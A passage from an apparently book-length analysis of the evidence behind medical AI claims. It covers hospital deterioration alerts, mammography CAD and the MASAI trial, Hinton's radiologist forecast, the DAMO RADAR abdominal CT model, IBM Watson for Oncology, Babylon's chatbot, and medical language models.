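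The hospitals had put a lot of work into the alarm. A committee began checking it at the main hospital in February 2023 and adjusted it because it was too sensitive, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review. The index behind the alarm updates every 15 minutes. When it reaches the top band, the software alerts a rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients in trouble, instead of relying on a busy ward nurse to notice a screen. The software holds back the alert if the patient is already in intensive care or has had a similar alert within six hours, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026).

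Pennic also writes that the study "proved" the effect, which is too strong a claim for a comparison of patients before and after a change. Staffing and treatment may have changed over the same period, and some of the hospitals were still moving to Epic's records system during the early rollout. The study also counts people whose score reached the high-risk band, and the score depends on what staff record. If the new system led nurses to record more observations, more patients with milder illness could have reached that band, which would have lowered the group's death rate even if no lives were saved.

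The study supports the whole programme as a promising way to use the index, but it can't show how many deaths the index prevented. The raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, and adjustment reduced it to 18%, which suggests that the later patients were at somewhat lower risk from the start. Rapid response teams saw 37.5% of the high-risk patients after the change, up from 25.3%. An 18% cut in the odds amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per 100 patients. If the whole benefit had come from the 12 extra visits per 100, about one extra visit in four would have had to save a life, which seems a lot. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway may account for part of the benefit, and the researchers credit staff training and greater awareness along with the alerts.

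A randomised trial of a different system, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, makes a real benefit more believable. It assigned 74 hospital units to work with or without a warning system based on nurses' notes. In about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Other attempts have done less well, and *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* calls the evidence of benefit to patients limited and inconsistent.

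*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* is another careful test of the Epic index itself, at one academic hospital. It compares patients just above the alarm threshold with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alarm. The rate of care escalations was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alarm, as HealthITAnalytics reports in *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk*. An escalation meant a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a call to the rapid response team. Fewer calls to that team therefore counted as success, whereas the alarm in New Jersey was supposed to help by prompting more of them. At this hospital the alarm went to ward nurses and doctors,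 who could act before a patient needed the team.

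## From reading one kind of image to replacing a specialist

People have drawn much larger conclusions from programs that read medical images than from the Epic sepsis model, because reading images can look like the whole of a radiologist's job. When a program matches radiologists on a set of stored scans, people conclude that it can read scans in general, and then that hospitals will need fewer radiologists, though the test shows neither.

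### The tasks in a radiologist's job

Most of the evidence comes from *reading studies*, in which programs or doctors interpret stored images and researchers score the answers. Diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time, according to an article by Deena Mousa that the economist Joshua Gans discusses. The table lists the main parts of the job and whether a typical reading study measures them.

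| Part of the job | Measured in a typical reading study? |
|---|---|
| Checking that a requested scan is the right one, and adjusting how staff carry it out | No |
| Supervising the scan | No |
| Finding and identifying abnormalities in the images | Yes, usually for one condition or a short list |
| Comparing the images with earlier ones and with the patient's history | Sometimes |
| Reporting something important that nobody asked about | Rarely |
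| Discussing results with other doctors and with patients | No |
| Performing procedures guided by images | No |
| Teaching junior doctors and the technologists who run the scanners | No |

Software may be able to do some of the unmeasured work. For example, a language model could probably check orders or explain results. But a high score for finding tumours is no evidence that a program can do either.

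### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The first image-reading software to spread widely was computer-aided detection, or CAD. It only marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the radiologist decides whether any of them needs follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising results in early studies, which mainly measured how often the software marked the cancers on selected mammograms.

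In 2001 American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%. California Healthline's *Study*, a 2007 news summary, reported that a system cost $50,000 to $175,000 and that Medicare paid about $20 extra per mammogram. At that rate a clinic could recover the price after 2,500 to 8,750 mammograms, whether or not the software found any cancers.

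The US National Institutes of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) announced a study of CAD in ordinary practice, led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis. It used records of 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, seven of which started using CAD during that time. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, the research network that supplied these records, later supported a second study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, which 271 radiologists had read with or without CAD.

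| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Women called back for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

At Fenton's seven facilities, CAD brought many more callbacks and about 20% more biopsies. Sensitivity rose, but only 156 women screened with CAD there had cancer, too few to tell whether the rise was real or due to chance. The radiologists were also still new to the software. The second study, which was much larger and covered years when radiologists had more experience with CAD, found no benefit.

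Among the 107 radiologists in the second study who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). CAD may have made them worse, or they may have used it for harder cases. By then, CAD was costing American insurers and patients more than $400 million a year.

### Why finding cancers in tests did not help

CAD could mark cancers, but cancer is rare among women who come for screening, so nearly all of its marks were false. If CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, which is an optimistic assumption, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist would have to dismiss these false marks and still act on the mark on the extra cancer.

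Radiologists often dismissed the correct marks too. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, gave eight radiologists 300 sets of mammograms, including 66 with cancers that had been missed in practice. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their callbacks by about 12%, but they ignored 71% of the correct marks. More than a fifth of the women in the study had cancer, compared with well under 1% in a screening clinic, where a radiologist has even more reason to expect that any given mark is false.

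A missing mark could also mislead. In another reading study, radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them. CAD tended to mark calcium deposits. Most are harmless, but cancer still confined to the milk ducts often shows up as calcium on a mammogram. Some of these early cancers never become dangerous. At Fenton's seven facilities, cancers confined to the ducts rose from 28% to 37% of all cancers found, while the total hardly changed.

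The early tests had therefore measured the software, but women's results depended on a radiologist using it. CAD gave a better result in England, where two people normally read each mammogram and a trial tested whether it could replace the second reader. In *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women to different methods of reading and found that one reader with CAD detected virtually the same number of cancers as two readers. This randomised result is stronger evidence than the American comparisons, but American clinics mostly used CAD differently, adding it to the work of a single reader.

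### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

Researchers in Sweden tested newer software in a trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

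Earlier reports from the trial showed that reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers detected rose by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The latest report covers *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. A method that saved work by missing cancers would lead to more interval cancers.

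*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), although the trial was not designed to give conclusive results on these smaller comparisons.

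The Lancet's press text, which ecancer carried, described the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is the best estimate, but the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did, but it did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

The figures also raise a question about the additional cancers. If sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening rather than in the interval afterwards, then

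cancers found at screening = interval cancers × sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity).

This gives about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Some would probably have been found later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Researchers will need longer follow-up to tell these apart and to measure any effect on deaths.

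MASAI is still much better evidence than CAD had when it spread through American clinics. The newer software is probably more accurate, but it was also used differently. Old CAD put marks on most mammograms and left the radiologist to decide which mattered. The Swedish software scored whole examinations, and only those with high scores went to a second reader, which saved radiologists' time. Using scores to assign readers works even if radiologists ignore the software's marks.

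Radiologists may well ignore some of the software's findings. In another screening trial, of nearly 55,000 women, radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human reader's opinion than the software's, even though the software found more cancers (Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*).

MASAI did not test the risk scores and the marks separately, so it can't show how much each contributed. The trial saved work by reducing second readings, so a clinic where only one radiologist reads each mammogram could not save work the same way. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial. Lead author Jessie Gommers, quoted in AJMC, suggested that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which would change how they spend their time without replacing them.

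### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a much broader claim in October 2016. The occasion was a conference in Toronto on machine learning and business, covered in the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). "People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton said. It was "completely obvious", in Hinton's view, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, because it could learn from many more scans than any person could. Hinton added that it might take ten years, but that there were plenty of radiologists already, according to the slightly paraphrased version in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

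Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time. Looking back, Gans separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans patients would need, and what regulators and insurers would allow.

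The advice turned out badly. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, the economist Christoph Herpfer said the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the following decade. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. Mousa gives a slightly earlier figure of $520,000, 48% above 2015 before allowing for inflation. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

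Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage does not bear on the forecast, because technologists run the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results.

These numbers also can't show whether software reads scans better than people do. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so radiologists would keep much of this work even if a program were more accurate. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also increased demand for scans.

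Hinton has since given up part of the claim. In 2025 he told the New York Times that his 2016 statement had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed, The Decoder reports. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. Cheaper reading leads to more scans, and he had misunderstood the job because he based his picture of it on a former student, a radiologist who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones.

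A rough calculation shows how much the number of scans would have to grow to protect radiologists' jobs. Suppose that reading takes a third of radiologists' time and that their other work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Software that cut reading time by 30% would save 10% of their time per scan, and an 11% rise in scans would offset the saving. If software did all the reading, scans would have to rise by 50% to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Demand might grow that much over many years, but radiologists could not rely on it to protect their jobs if the change were sudden.

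### A program that reads the whole abdomen

Hinton's claim about reading ability has held up better than his advice, though it took longer than five years. For most of the decade, the main obstacle was the range of findings that software had to recognize. Mousa points out that most radiology software looks for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Gans concluded that software that could diagnose an image without being told what to look for was still far away.

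In September 2026, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published a program called DAMO RADAR in *Science*. It checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions at once. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!", describes how it works. Earlier programs that looked at the whole abdomen at once tended to miss small abnormalities. The developers watched radiologists go through a scan organ by organ and built RADAR to do the same. It learned by matching each organ in a scan to the relevant part of the hospital's existing report, so doctors didn't have to label the images by hand.

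RADAR's average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.913 in internal tests to about 0.895 at eight other centres. On the same scans, its average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals. When radiologists used it as an aid, their sensitivity rose by 10% and their reading time fell by 31%.

This is strong evidence that one program can read a wide range of conditions about as well as experienced specialists, at least for one part of the body and one kind of scan. Its usefulness on a ward depends partly on false alarms, which increase as the list of conditions grows. A program with 95% specificity for each of 146 conditions would raise about seven false alarms on a scan of a patient with none of them. RADAR's developers can set stricter thresholds, but the program would then miss more disease.

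### Findings nobody asked about

A radiologist asked about a spot on the lung must also report a collapsed lung if the scan shows one. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether general AI models do the same. Shin generated 64 short written cases, each describing a lung nodule (a small spot that may be cancer) and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs. Shin then gave each case to four models with different instructions.

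When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Shin then tested three larger models on 24 of the cases. Under the narrower instructions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding in its valid answers, though only nine usable pairs remained for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83 to 96%.

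The models can fairly be said to have just followed instructions in one part of the experiment, where Shin told them to report only the nodule and all four smaller models did so. But a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid mentioning an emergency, and a doctor would be expected to mention it. Shin also notes that instructions narrow people's attention. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla that researchers had added.

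The written cases stated the dangerous finding, so they tested whether the models would report it, not whether they could see it in an image. Shin also tried images, adding a star or a faint disc to 12 pictures and asking models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The star was not a sign of disease, though, and two of the 12 pictures turned out not to be X-rays. Shin worked alone and had two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, score the answers, with spot checks. The models also differed so much that the results are a poor guide to models Shin did not test.

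Even so, the experiment shows how a reading study can miss a serious fault. The four smaller models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so they would have scored well in a study that assessed only the nodule. The fault matters little while a radiologist also looks at the scan. If a hospital removes the radiologist because the program is good at nodules, nobody is responsible for noticing anything else on the scan.

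The fault may be fairly easy to fix. Shin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check GPT-4o mini's reports against the original descriptions for omissions. Claude recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases, but it also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no second dangerous finding. Asking a model to describe everything can also produce false findings. When GPT-4o was told to describe all it saw, it reported an artificial object in 36% of the pictures that had none.

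### Reading without a radiologist

RADAR's results make it more plausible that software could report some scans without a radiologist. There is also evidence that software can find disease where radiologists would not normally look. When researchers ran an earlier DAMO program for pancreatic cancer on the records of 20,530 people, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. The program used CT scans taken without contrast dye, on which such tumours are very hard to see.

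But beating most radiologists on a set of scans is a case test, and in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram. A direct test of autonomous reading would take scans the software classified as normal, randomly assign some to have no human reader, and follow the patients to see whose disease was missed. It would count every serious finding, including types the software isn't designed to detect. Because missed disease would be rare, the trial would need a great many patients.

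Even after a good result, the payment rules would remain an obstacle, as would uncertainty about who is responsible when the software misses a diagnosis. Insurers are wary because one faulty program could harm many more patients than one careless radiologist.

When software automates only part of a job, somebody still has to recognise its mistakes. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to do this. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Hangzhou hospital, worries that junior doctors write reports close to a senior doctor's standard with AI but fall back to their old level without it. Xiao wants them to read each scan before they see the software's answer and, when it has found something they missed, to work out why. That would help preserve their skill, but it would also use up some of the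 time the software saves.

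## Watson for Oncology and Babylon: broad products sold ahead of evidence

IBM and the British company Babylon made claims about as broad as Hinton's forecast about radiologists, but they made them for systems they were selling. Hospitals, investors and patients therefore had to decide whether to rely on the systems before there was much evidence from use.

### From a quiz show to cancer care

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering program Watson beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. In an advertisement the next day, IBM said it was already exploring how to apply Watson's skills "to the rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia". Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson*, reports that the program's lead scientist was urging caution inside the company.

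The quiz tested whether a program could find a short factual answer in a large store of text. Choosing a cancer treatment is different because specialists often disagree about the right answer, and the facts about a patient are scattered through notes full of abbreviations.

In March 2012 IBM agreed to develop a commercial advisory program with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, according to Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*. The product, Watson for Oncology, was on sale by the mid-2010s. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the program sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with articles to support its advice.

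The hospital described the aim modestly, as "to support the broader oncology community of physicians", in a passage that Science-Based Medicine quotes. IBM went further. One of its sales representatives said the program could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, said that the amount of data removed any bias from having a single hospital train it. (IBM later said that DiSanzo had meant Watson in general.)

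Both remarks come from a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. It found that the recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The program searched the literature only for supporting material, and it did not learn from whether patients lived or died. At one training session, three specialists had to decide what it should recommend when bladder cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy, although there was little evidence for any option.

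Watson for Oncology therefore resembled the expert systems of the 1970s in many ways, including the difficulty of keeping its knowledge current. Mark Kris, who led the hospital's training of the program, said guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week and the program could not be updated that fast. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer.

A second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), drew on slides that Andrew Norden, a senior IBM doctor, had presented to colleagues in mid-2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the program for each cancer, using "synthetic" cases of patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian. Yet IBM's website in February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical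 cases", and in 2018 a senior vice president said that Watson had taken in data on all of the hospital's past patients and their results.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that old records reflect old treatments, and that invented cases let its doctors cover a wider range of options. Such cases are a reasonable way to pass on specialists' current opinions, but they can't show which treatments work because they have no real patient outcomes.

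The slides also mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the program suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although that drug carries a warning about fatal bleeding. The hospital believed this happened during testing and did not involve a real patient, and the slides did not report harm to anyone. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the program covered 13 cancers and had received 11 software updates in a year. It added that its cancer and genetics products together had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. These figures do not measure whether patients benefited.

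### The MD Anderson project

In June 2012 IBM began a separate project with the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Their Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to help doctors elsewhere give the same standard of care as MD Anderson's specialists. It started with one blood disorder. After eight months it added five more types of leukaemia, and two years later lung cancer, according to the trade magazine CIO. The partners extended IBM's contract 12 times.

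A university audit found that MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on its IBM Watson collaboration and bypassed procurement rules (*Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*, The Cancer Letter, 2017). About $39 million went to IBM and most of the rest to the consultancy PwC. According to the technology site Ars Technica, the auditors also found that MD Anderson paid invoices whether or not it had received the services, and that some fees were just below the level that required the governing board's approval. In September 2016 no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and the agreement with IBM described it as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

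*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes IBM's reply that the audit had assessed procurement rather than the system, and that the lung cancer adviser had reached 90% accuracy. IBM was right about the audit's scope, since the auditors had expressly declined to judge the science. The 90% figure came from the cancer centre's staff, who were describing an internal pilot and also said that the adviser needed significant updating before they could test it further. MM&M reports that IBM also claimed MD Anderson could have put the system into use, but this claim is hard to reconcile with the wording of the agreement.

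One obstacle was that MD Anderson switched to a new electronic records system in 2016 and nobody adapted the adviser to it. The adviser, which was meant for doctors across the country, could no longer work with the records at the hospital where it was built.

Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was much harder than anyone had expected. She added that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal patterns that would improve treatment. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, argued that goals naturally shift in research, but conceded that the incomplete records made it impossible to tell whether the contractors had met the revised goals. Nobody could therefore check the results against the goals, which is the step that ends a promise-requirement cycle.

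### What agreement with doctors measures

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which the program and the local doctors chose the same treatment:

concordance = cases in which they agree / all cases compared.

Suppose a hospital tries the program on 100 patients, and the program agrees with the doctors about 95 of them. The doctors follow their own plans for the other five. Concordance is 95%, but every patient gets the treatment they would have had without the program.

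At a second hospital, the program's recommendations match the doctors' for only 40 of 100 patients. In 50 of the other 60 cases, it recommends a drug that the country's health insurance doesn't cover. The program's advice and the doctors' advice may each be good for the country it is based on. To find out whether the program helps, researchers would need to know how often doctors changed their plans after seeing its advice, and whether those patients did better as a result.

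The result also depends on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full details for 1,738 cases. In 55% of them, the doctors chose one of the program's "recommended" treatments. Also counting the "for consideration" treatments raised agreement to 84%. In another 10% of cases, the doctors chose a treatment the program advised against.

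Wu, Aseem and colleagues found 26 studies of the program (*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, 2026). The table shows some of their results.

| Country and cancer | Patients | Agreement with "recommended" | Also counting "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China, breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
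| China, metastatic breast | 102 | 18% | 28% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| South Korea, colorectal | 69 | 46% | 87% |
| China, colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea, stomach | 65 | 42% | 88% |
| China, stomach | 42 | Not given | 12% |
| China, ovarian | 24 | Not given | 96% |

Some disagreements reflected local practice. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) examined 38 stomach cancer patients in Korea for whom the program's first choice differed from the doctors'. For 19 of them, the doctors had chosen S-1, a drug combination used much more in Korea than in the United States. Two good plans can also differ within the same guidelines. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), from the same hospital, found that 97% of the doctors'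 plans and about 90% of the program's advice fitted the same American guidelines, but the doctors' plan matched a treatment the program had labelled "recommended" in only 46% of cases.

Other disagreements revealed faults in the program. When Korean insurance began paying for newer biological drugs for metastatic colorectal cancer, doctors started using them, but the program still favoured older chemotherapy, and agreement fell from 64% to 20%. In a Chinese study of nearly 2,000 breast cancer patients, doctors attributed a third of the disagreements to the program's advice departing from the American guidelines, and only 11% to treatments being unavailable in China.

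Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology*, concluded from the differences between countries that the program needed to be adapted to local practice. Adapting it would raise its agreement with local doctors but could also make its advice redundant. Nan Chen, who managed the program at a hospital in Bangkok, said doctors there were not very interested in hearing guidance they had just taught the program.

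Chen saw much more value in Watson for Oncology at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed the program's advice almost every time. Chen's company owned most of that hospital. An American study in Wu and colleagues' review also suggests that the program influenced less experienced doctors most. Doctors new to breast cancer agreed with it in 62.5% of cases before seeing its advice and 87.9% afterwards, while breast cancer specialists' agreement stayed at 80.8%. Doctors without specialist training may therefore have had the most to gain from the program, but they were also the least likely to notice its mistakes.

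Three Chinese studies found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched the program's advice. In one, stomach cancer patients survived an average of 30.0 months when it matched and 16.4 months when it didn't. This is weak evidence that the advice prolonged life, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when patients are frail or have advanced disease, and those patients tend to die sooner whatever their treatment.

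In his slides, Norden said that IBM's concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company. Yet he and Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, were both co-authors of the Indian study in the table, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018). Norden also told STAT that the program didn't need a trial before it was sold, arguing that nobody had run one for parachutes either. His private doubt and public confidence fit the certainty trough.

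By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M. Watson Health brought in nearly $1 billion but did not make a profit, so in January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its data and analytics products to the investment firm Francisco Partners. None of the 26 studies was a randomised trial, so nobody knows whether Watson for Oncology helped patients.

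### Babylon's examination score

Babylon, founded in London in 2013, offered video appointments with doctors and a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised them how urgently they needed care. In November 2017 the company launched GP at Hand, which let patients register with a National Health Service practice and see its doctors by video.

On 27 June 2018 Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on questions like those in the qualifying examination for British general practitioners, whose average pass mark was 72%. It also said that the software could give health advice on a par with practising doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the examination, does not publish past papers, so Babylon assembled its test from publicly available questions. Trainees must also show that they can handle consultations, which the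 software did not have to do. The college rejected the comparison with its members. The score was evidence of some medical knowledge, as examination scores later were for language models, but it was weak evidence of how safely the chatbot would advise someone at home.

Babylon also released a study of 100 written cases. The software included the right condition among its suggestions in 80% of them, compared with an average of 84% for seven doctors. Independent judges considered its advice on urgency safe in 97% of cases, and the doctors' advice safe in 93%. The judges also found the software's advice appropriate about as often as the doctors', so it did not achieve its safety score by sending everyone to hospital.

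Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong criticised the study in *The Lancet* later that year. They pointed out that doctors, rather than members of the public, had entered the symptoms. The study also had few cases and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They concluded that the study offered no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and that the software might do much worse.

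David Watkins, a cancer specialist, spent several years testing Babylon's chatbot with invented patients and posting its mistakes online. In one widely reported example from 2019, it suggested a possible heart attack to a man with chest pain, but a panic attack to a woman with the same symptoms. The company answered in 2020 that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and found only 20 genuine errors. These figures don't give an error rate for ordinary users, because Watkins was looking for weaknesses and Babylon decided which errors were genuine. Even a few such errors matter, though, because a user may not consult any other source of advice that day.

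British rules allowed Babylon to register the chatbot as a low-risk medical device, so the company certified it without an outside assessment. In December 2020 the medicines and devices regulator wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns.

### Why Babylon collapsed

Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. In August 2023, its American business closed and its British one went into administration, a form of insolvency. eMed bought much of the British business.

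The chatbot's errors probably contributed little to this directly. Most of Babylon's 2022 revenue of about $1.1 billion came from American insurers, which paid it a fixed amount per member to cover care. Babylon lost money when members' care cost more than this, and it was also paying for rapid expansion. After its share price fell, it struggled to raise more money, and a rescue deal failed.

Babylon's claims about AI may have contributed indirectly to its collapse. It told investors that technology would make care cheaper, which helped it raise money and take on contracts that would be profitable only if that was true. The collapse is evidence against that business plan, but it doesn't show how accurate the chatbot was. A company with a better chatbot could have failed for the same reasons.

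### What buyers could have checked

Hospitals had some reason to trust IBM, because the doctors who trained its program worked at one of the world's best-known cancer centres. Some also had reasons to buy it unrelated to how well it worked. According to Norden's slides, a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM, "We bought it for marketing", and said the hospital couldn't use it for most cases. People who used Babylon's chatbot had less information to judge it by. They saw a convenient app connected to an NHS service, and Britain's health secretary had publicly praised it.

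A large hospital could test IBM's program on its own patients. One in Copenhagen did, found that its doctors agreed with the program in only about 33% of cases, and decided not to buy it. Concordance was useful here because it showed that the advice did not suit Danish practice. The Mongolian hospital had no specialists who could make such a comparison, and a person with chest pain can't judge whether a chatbot has overlooked a heart attack.

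Buyers of Watson for Oncology could have asked how many cases IBM had used for each cancer, who had written them and whether the patients were real. They could also have run a blinded comparison, like the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, asking outside specialists whether they preferred the program's plan or the doctors' plan when the two differed. IBM charged $200 to $1,000 per patient, so a hospital treating 500 patients a year would have paid $100,000 to $500,000 a year. Reviewing a hundred past cases first would probably have cost much less.

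The NHS could have asked independent researchers to study patients who typed their own symptoms into Babylon's chatbot, and compare its advice with what doctors later found. The study would have needed to follow up people the chatbot told to stay at home, since the most dangerous mistakes would have been among them.

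## Language models: claims of general medical competence and the tests behind them

Babylon supported the claims for its chatbot with an examination score and a study of 100 written cases. Since 2022, companies that build large language models have made broader claims and published much more evidence for them, but nearly all of it still comes from case tests.

### From examination scores to video consultations

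In April 2023 Michael Moor and colleagues predicted in *Nature* that "generalist medical AI" would carry out "a diverse set of tasks using very little or no task-specific labelled data". They were proposing this kind of AI and had no finished system. Google's Med-PaLM model, announced in December 2022, had already scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, where about 60% is a pass. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% a few months later.

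Later claims covered more of a doctor's job. In January 2024 Google introduced AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat. It matched or beat primary care doctors in tests with actors playing patients. In June 2025 Microsoft presented its "diagnostic orchestrator" as a step toward "medical superintelligence" and said that it solved hard cases about four times as often as experienced doctors. In 2026 Nagda, Lee and colleagues announced "the first demonstration of expert-level AI in real-time clinical video consultations" in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*. They also wrote that the system, a video version of AMIE, was not ready for use with real patients.

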